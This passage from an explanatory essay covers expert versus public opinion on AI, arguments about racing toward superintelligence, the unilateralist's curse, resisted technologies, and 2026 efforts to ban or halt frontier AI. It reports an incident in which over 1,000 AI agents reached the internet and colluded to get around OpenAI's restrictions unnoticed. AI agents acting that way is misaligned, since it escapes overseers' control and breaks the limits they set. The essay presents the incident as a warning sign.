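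But people who expect more from AI don't necessarily like it more. In both of Anthropic's surveys, those who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that users whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about losing jobs to it. In Bryson Gillette's poll, the Americans who scored highest on a quiz about AI were the most opposed to building superhuman AI now.

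Dreksler and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that knowledge of AI's prospects does not fully explain why researchers and the public disagree. The two groups gave similar forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience, and the median respondent in each gave it a 50 percent chance by 2050. Yet the groups differed by 25 percentage points over whether to ban it. Some of that disagreement may be about danger, since 59 percent of the public and 46 percent of researchers thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI. But that gap is only 13 points, so researchers also seem to be more willing to accept the danger, or more reluctant to let governments decide.

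### Careers and money

People who find a technology fascinating are more likely to make a career of it than people who think it should not exist. AI experts would therefore be more favourable towards AI than the public even if studying it changed no one's opinion.

Experts also differ from the public demographically. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, 91 percent of respondents were men. In Zhang and Dafoe's poll of the public, 39 percent of men but 25 percent of women supported developing high-level machine intelligence. At those rates, support would be 38 percent in a group that was 91 percent male and 32 percent in a group that was half male. Sex could therefore explain about 6 points of a gap between experts and the public, far less than the 39 points in Pew's surveys. Income and education would explain some more.

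Self-selection can also bring worried people into the field, because some join out of fear of what others will build. According to Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI tended to give higher probabilities of disaster. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity.

It is also now a public company worth $1 trillion, so employees who own shares have a strong reason to hope that AI will be as powerful as they predict. This can influence even sincere predictions, since people easily believe what would make them rich. But the public has financial interests too. A translator who expects to lose her income to AI has as much reason to think badly of it as an engineer with shares has to think well of it.

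The superforecasters provide a check on both explanations. They qualified by predicting world events accurately, not by working in AI, and most presumably have no unusual stake in it. If careers and money were the main reasons for experts' optimism, superforecasters' views should be closer to the public's, but they were 12 points more optimistic than the experts. This makes bias less likely to be the main explanation. It does not rule out bias, because superforecasters may resemble experts in other ways, such as education and income. A direct test would compare researchers who own shares in AI companies with similar researchers who do not.

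### Different ideas of the question

Some of the gap may come from people interpreting the same question differently. When a pollster asks whether AI will be good for the country, a biologist may think of new drugs and a parent may think of a child who lets a chatbot do her homework, so their answers could differ and both be right.

The two groups also get different ways to avoid answering. Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew often lets the public say "not sure", and that around a fifth do on some questions. In Anthropic's survey of the public, 12 to 21 percent chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the results. The 39 percent who expected a Nobel-level discovery would therefore be 31 to 34 percent of everyone asked. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

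The surveys also scored mixed views differently. AI Impacts counted researchers as optimists if they gave good outcomes even slightly more probability than bad ones. A member of the public with the same mixed feelings could have chosen a neutral answer in Zhang and Dafoe's poll, where only 26 percent expected high-level machine intelligence to be good for humanity. Comparing that figure with the 68.3 percent of researchers counted as optimists makes the gap look larger than it is.

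On some subjects, experts and the public hardly differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 68.4 percent of experts and 66.7 percent of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, likewise found that Americans shared some of the main concerns of the technologists, policymakers and scholars they had consulted earlier. In their poll, 69 percent of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, and 64 percent thought it would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. However, experts are much more hopeful than the public about what AI will help people do. In the institute's survey, 58 percent of experts thought it would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 37 percent of the public.

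## Whether widespread resistance could stop a singularity

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, but a few companies and governments decide what to build. Everyone else can influence them only indirectly, through elections, courts, markets and moral pressure. Even leaders who share the public's fears may carry on, because they expect a rival to build whatever they give up.

### Vinge's argument from competition

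In his 1993 paper, Vinge acknowledged that computers might never become powerful enough for a singularity. But he thought that if one was possible, it would happen, even if every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought competition would favor machines without safety rules, since rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable.

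The argument assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence first will benefit from it, which may not be true. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, points out that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of this one may be the AI.

Suppose a government scores a world without superintelligence at 0, building one before its rival at 10, and the rival building one first at −10. If whoever builds it loses control, which has probability *q*, the score is −100 for everybody. If the rival has stopped, building superintelligence is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is negative once *q* is above 10/110, or about 9 percent. If the rival is still building and the two are evenly matched, racing is worth −100*q*. Staying out is worth −10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is lower.

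A government that put the risk of an accident at 20 percent would therefore prefer that nobody build the machine, but would still race a rival that was building one. Vinge was right that fear alone need not end a race. But the race is not inevitable, because if each government could see that the other had stopped, neither would want to start again. The example assumes that racing does not make an accident more likely. If haste raised the risk from 10 percent to 20, staying out would be slightly better even when the rival was certain to build.

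Vinge thought people could have some influence over the outcome of a singularity. He compared it to an avalanche, which something small can set off, and suggested that people could try to start it in a less dangerous way.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers took refusal more seriously than Vinge did. He sorted the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

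A structural obstacle would keep machines from improving themselves very far. Human intelligence might be close to the highest level possible, or people might be unable to design anything smarter than themselves. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 percent improvement led to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains would never total more than about 21 percent. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubted that returns would diminish, because small differences in ability between people lead to large differences in what they invent.

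If there were a correlation obstacle, machines could keep getting better at one thing, such as programming, without getting much better at science, war or making peace.

A manifestation obstacle keeps people or machines from bringing about an intelligence explosion even though they are capable of it. A nuclear war or an energy shortage might do this, but Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were more likely. People might lose interest in building such machines, which he called disinclination, or use law, money or force to stop others, which he called active prevention. He thought it far from obvious that either would happen, or that prevention could work indefinitely.

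The first superhuman systems might also refuse to build successors, either because their designers made them unwilling or because they realised that successors would not serve their interests. A single system eager to build a better one could still bring about a singularity despite this reluctance if it came first, but other powerful systems might already be able to restrain it if it came later.

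In a footnote, Chalmers describes discussing with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the military or another part of the government might try to prevent human-level or superhuman AI. The consensus was that the government would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build such AI first. This was one conversation, but President Trump used the same reasoning in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

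### The unilateralist's curse

Even without a race, one overoptimistic party could be enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts only if he or she judges the step worthwhile. If the step is in fact harmful and each of *n* parties independently has a probability *p* of misjudging it, the chance that somebody takes it is

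1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table shows this chance, in percent.

| Number of parties | Each errs 1% of the time | Each errs 5% of the time | Each errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 23 | 41 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 65 |
| 20 | 18 | 64 | 88 |

If ten parties each judge correctly 95 percent of the time whether to avoid a harmful step, there is still a 40 percent chance that at least one will take it. The outcome depends on the most optimistic member, even though the group's average judgment may be excellent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value.

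One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Building a superintelligence would cost far more than importing rabbits. The formula has no term for cost, but cost affects *n*, which stays small if only a handful of companies and states can afford the attempt and will grow if the machines become cheaper to build.

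The formula also assumes that the parties make mistakes independently. If all ten laboratories study the same safety tests and reason the same way, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful launch could be as low as 5 percent. But if they reconsider every year with fresh evidence, they could make a new mistake each time.

The parties in the model cannot stop one another, whereas real governments can pass laws, cut off supplies of chips or threaten force. If the ten parties voted and obeyed the majority, a wrong decision would require at least six to make the same mistake, a chance of about three in a million. The power to block can also do harm. If ten countries must all ratify a good treaty and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 40 percent chance of failing.

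Finally, the model leaves out self-interest. A company that expects to make a fortune may go ahead even when it thinks the step is bad for everyone else, so the danger could be greater than the formula implies.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that well-meaning people be less willing to act alone. Such people could share their evidence, demand stronger evidence before acting, or defer to a law or a vote even when they disagree with it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak.

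They also point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project would be biased in its favour, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. A vote among AI laboratories on whether to build a superintelligence would have this bias, because few people who oppose building one will have founded a company to do so.

In 1939 Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left Los Alamos when Germany no longer seemed close to a bomb, realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off the British atomic bomb project.

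### Technologies that people resisted

People have sometimes given up profitable technologies out of concern for others, so Vinge's argument does not apply to every technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects such cases. The table shows the three that the group has investigated, with its rough estimates of what people gave up, from *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

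| Technology | Estimated loss | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them |
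| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards risk blame for harm but get little credit for speed |

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, adds many more examples, including human cloning and genetic modification. Countries barely pursue either, although no worldwide agreement binds them all and she thinks modified citizens could make a country more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist for editing the genes of babies. Grace concludes that people "make real choices about technology" and that economic forces are weaker than many assume.

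The restraint on human cloning is good evidence that a moral norm can hold worldwide, but it hardly tests Vinge's claim. A cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up and is no smarter than the original, so a country that refuses to clone people loses very little to one that does. Biological weapons offered a clearer military advantage, and the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the best example of a government doing in secret what others consider unethical.

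Restraint seems to have worked best when scientists turned against a technology early, before many careers and companies depended on it. A small scientific community can enforce a norm very effectively, but one prestigious member can undo it. Geoengineering research was almost taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold.

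Norms were also stronger when regulators could see and punish violations. Nobody can hide the construction of a nuclear power station for long, and a drug company that infected volunteers without permission might not survive the scandal. Accidents helped keep the rules popular, and opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima.

Early restraint could reinforce itself, as it did with nuclear power. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity made new power stations cheaper by the same fraction. From about 1970, opposition and regulation in some countries reduced the number of stations built, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and high costs then became another reason not to build.

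The people who develop a technology also don't always profit from its benefits. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits millions of people, but the company that builds the reactor cannot charge them for it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, since perhaps no one in a position to act was very tempted.

Opponents of AI lack several advantages that opponents of nuclear power had. AI already supports many careers and large companies that expect to keep much of the profit. A data centre training a dangerous system may look just like one updating a search engine. Limits on AI's use could also slow developers' learning less than limits on nuclear power slowed engineers' learning, because developers might make a system much more powerful without releasing it.

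The most important difference between nuclear power and superintelligence is that each country could decide about nuclear power for itself. Italy banned it while France accepted it, and each lived with its own decision. If a single superintelligence anywhere could endanger everyone, the kind of partial restraint seen with nuclear power would not be enough.

These cases are much stronger evidence that resistance could delay a singularity than that it could prevent one permanently. Grace complains that people who worry about AI often treat a temporary delay as worthless. Ten more years would give safety researchers time to work and let some people live out their lives undisturbed, though others would die waiting for a cure. A delay could also backfire if companies stockpiled chips and then made sudden progress when it ended.

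### A bill to ban superintelligence

The most ambitious attempt at active prevention so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public.

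Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that do. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would seek agreements and use export controls to keep other countries from building one.

The sponsors of a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence can point to warning signs, as opponents of nuclear power did. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, uses as its main example an incident at OpenAI involving more than 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

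Some employees of AI companies support Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Most voters in a Data for Progress poll also supported the bill, but Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

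Opponents of a halt often repeat Vinge's argument, with China as the "someone else". Reason (2026) quotes Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, calling Sanders's earlier proposal for a moratorium on data centres "China First". Trump says the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". If so, it could stop for a while without China catching up, but not permanently. Sanders accepts that the two countries must cooperate, and compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

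In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, objects to a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. He would consider a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, until people know more about regulating AI and making it safe. Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but repeal would need a majority, whereas a temporary pause ends unless someone renews it.

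Another objection is that people would lose the benefits of more capable AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that such AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and calls banning these advances "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and says the bill would not pause all AI. But the bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that only equals people, and some cures may require AI that capable.

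The definition is a further problem because the bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. Supporters could reply that those systems are dangerous and should be banned, but fewer people might support a bill that bans some existing products as well as guarding against future ones. By November Casar was giving priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the process behind an intelligence explosion.

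### A lawsuit against the developers

Some opponents have gone to court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

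A lawsuit doesn't need a majority in Congress, and even an unsuccessful one might force companies to reveal how they assess the danger. However, judges may be reluctant to stop a whole field of research because of a disaster that has not happened and that experts disagree about. A victory would bind only the companies in the case, so other developers, including those in China, could continue. It might also discourage executives from speaking openly about risks, since the plaintiffs are using their candour against them.

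### Whether the United States and China could agree

Some leading developers say they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. These statements are easy to make while nobody else is stopping, but they fit the example of two governments that race only because each expects the other to.

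Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, although experts criticised the summit for producing no breakthrough (The News International, *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Such a channel could keep an accident from turning into a conflict, but it does not limit what either country builds.

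Toby Ord, who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, argued in July that the two countries could eventually agree not to build a superintelligence. He expects the danger to become more obvious as AI improves. Leaders now have to imagine it, but they would then see it in existing systems and want to protect their families and countries.

He also thinks racing to dominate a rival is a poor strategy. If the United States came close to a technology that could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong reason to attack before the technology was ready. People who plan to get there first often ignore how the rival would react if it noticed. An agreement might therefore be safer, even for a government that cared only about its own power.

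Each side would have to check that the other was complying. Ord thinks people who call verification impossible have usually spent less than a day on the problem. He mentions chips that report their location, inspections of data centres, and the destruction of equal amounts of computing power. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union found they could prove to each other that they were giving up bombers by sawing the planes in half and pulling the pieces apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them.

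Checking compliance with limits on AI would be harder than counting bombers. Smugglers have taken an unknown number of chips into China. Better software also lets developers do more with the same chips, so a limit that was safe one year might be too generous the next. A moratorium could also leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ended. Ord acknowledges this danger but suggests restricting the equipment for making advanced chips, which only a handful of companies produce. He adds that a long moratorium might come to seem normal and discourage investors from betting on its end.

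His hope that leaders will see the danger in time depends on AI improving gradually. He warns that AI that speeds up its own development might fit five years of progress into one, without the smaller accidents that would otherwise frighten governments into acting. An agreement that relies on visible danger is therefore least likely when AI improves this quickly, which is also when people would most need one.
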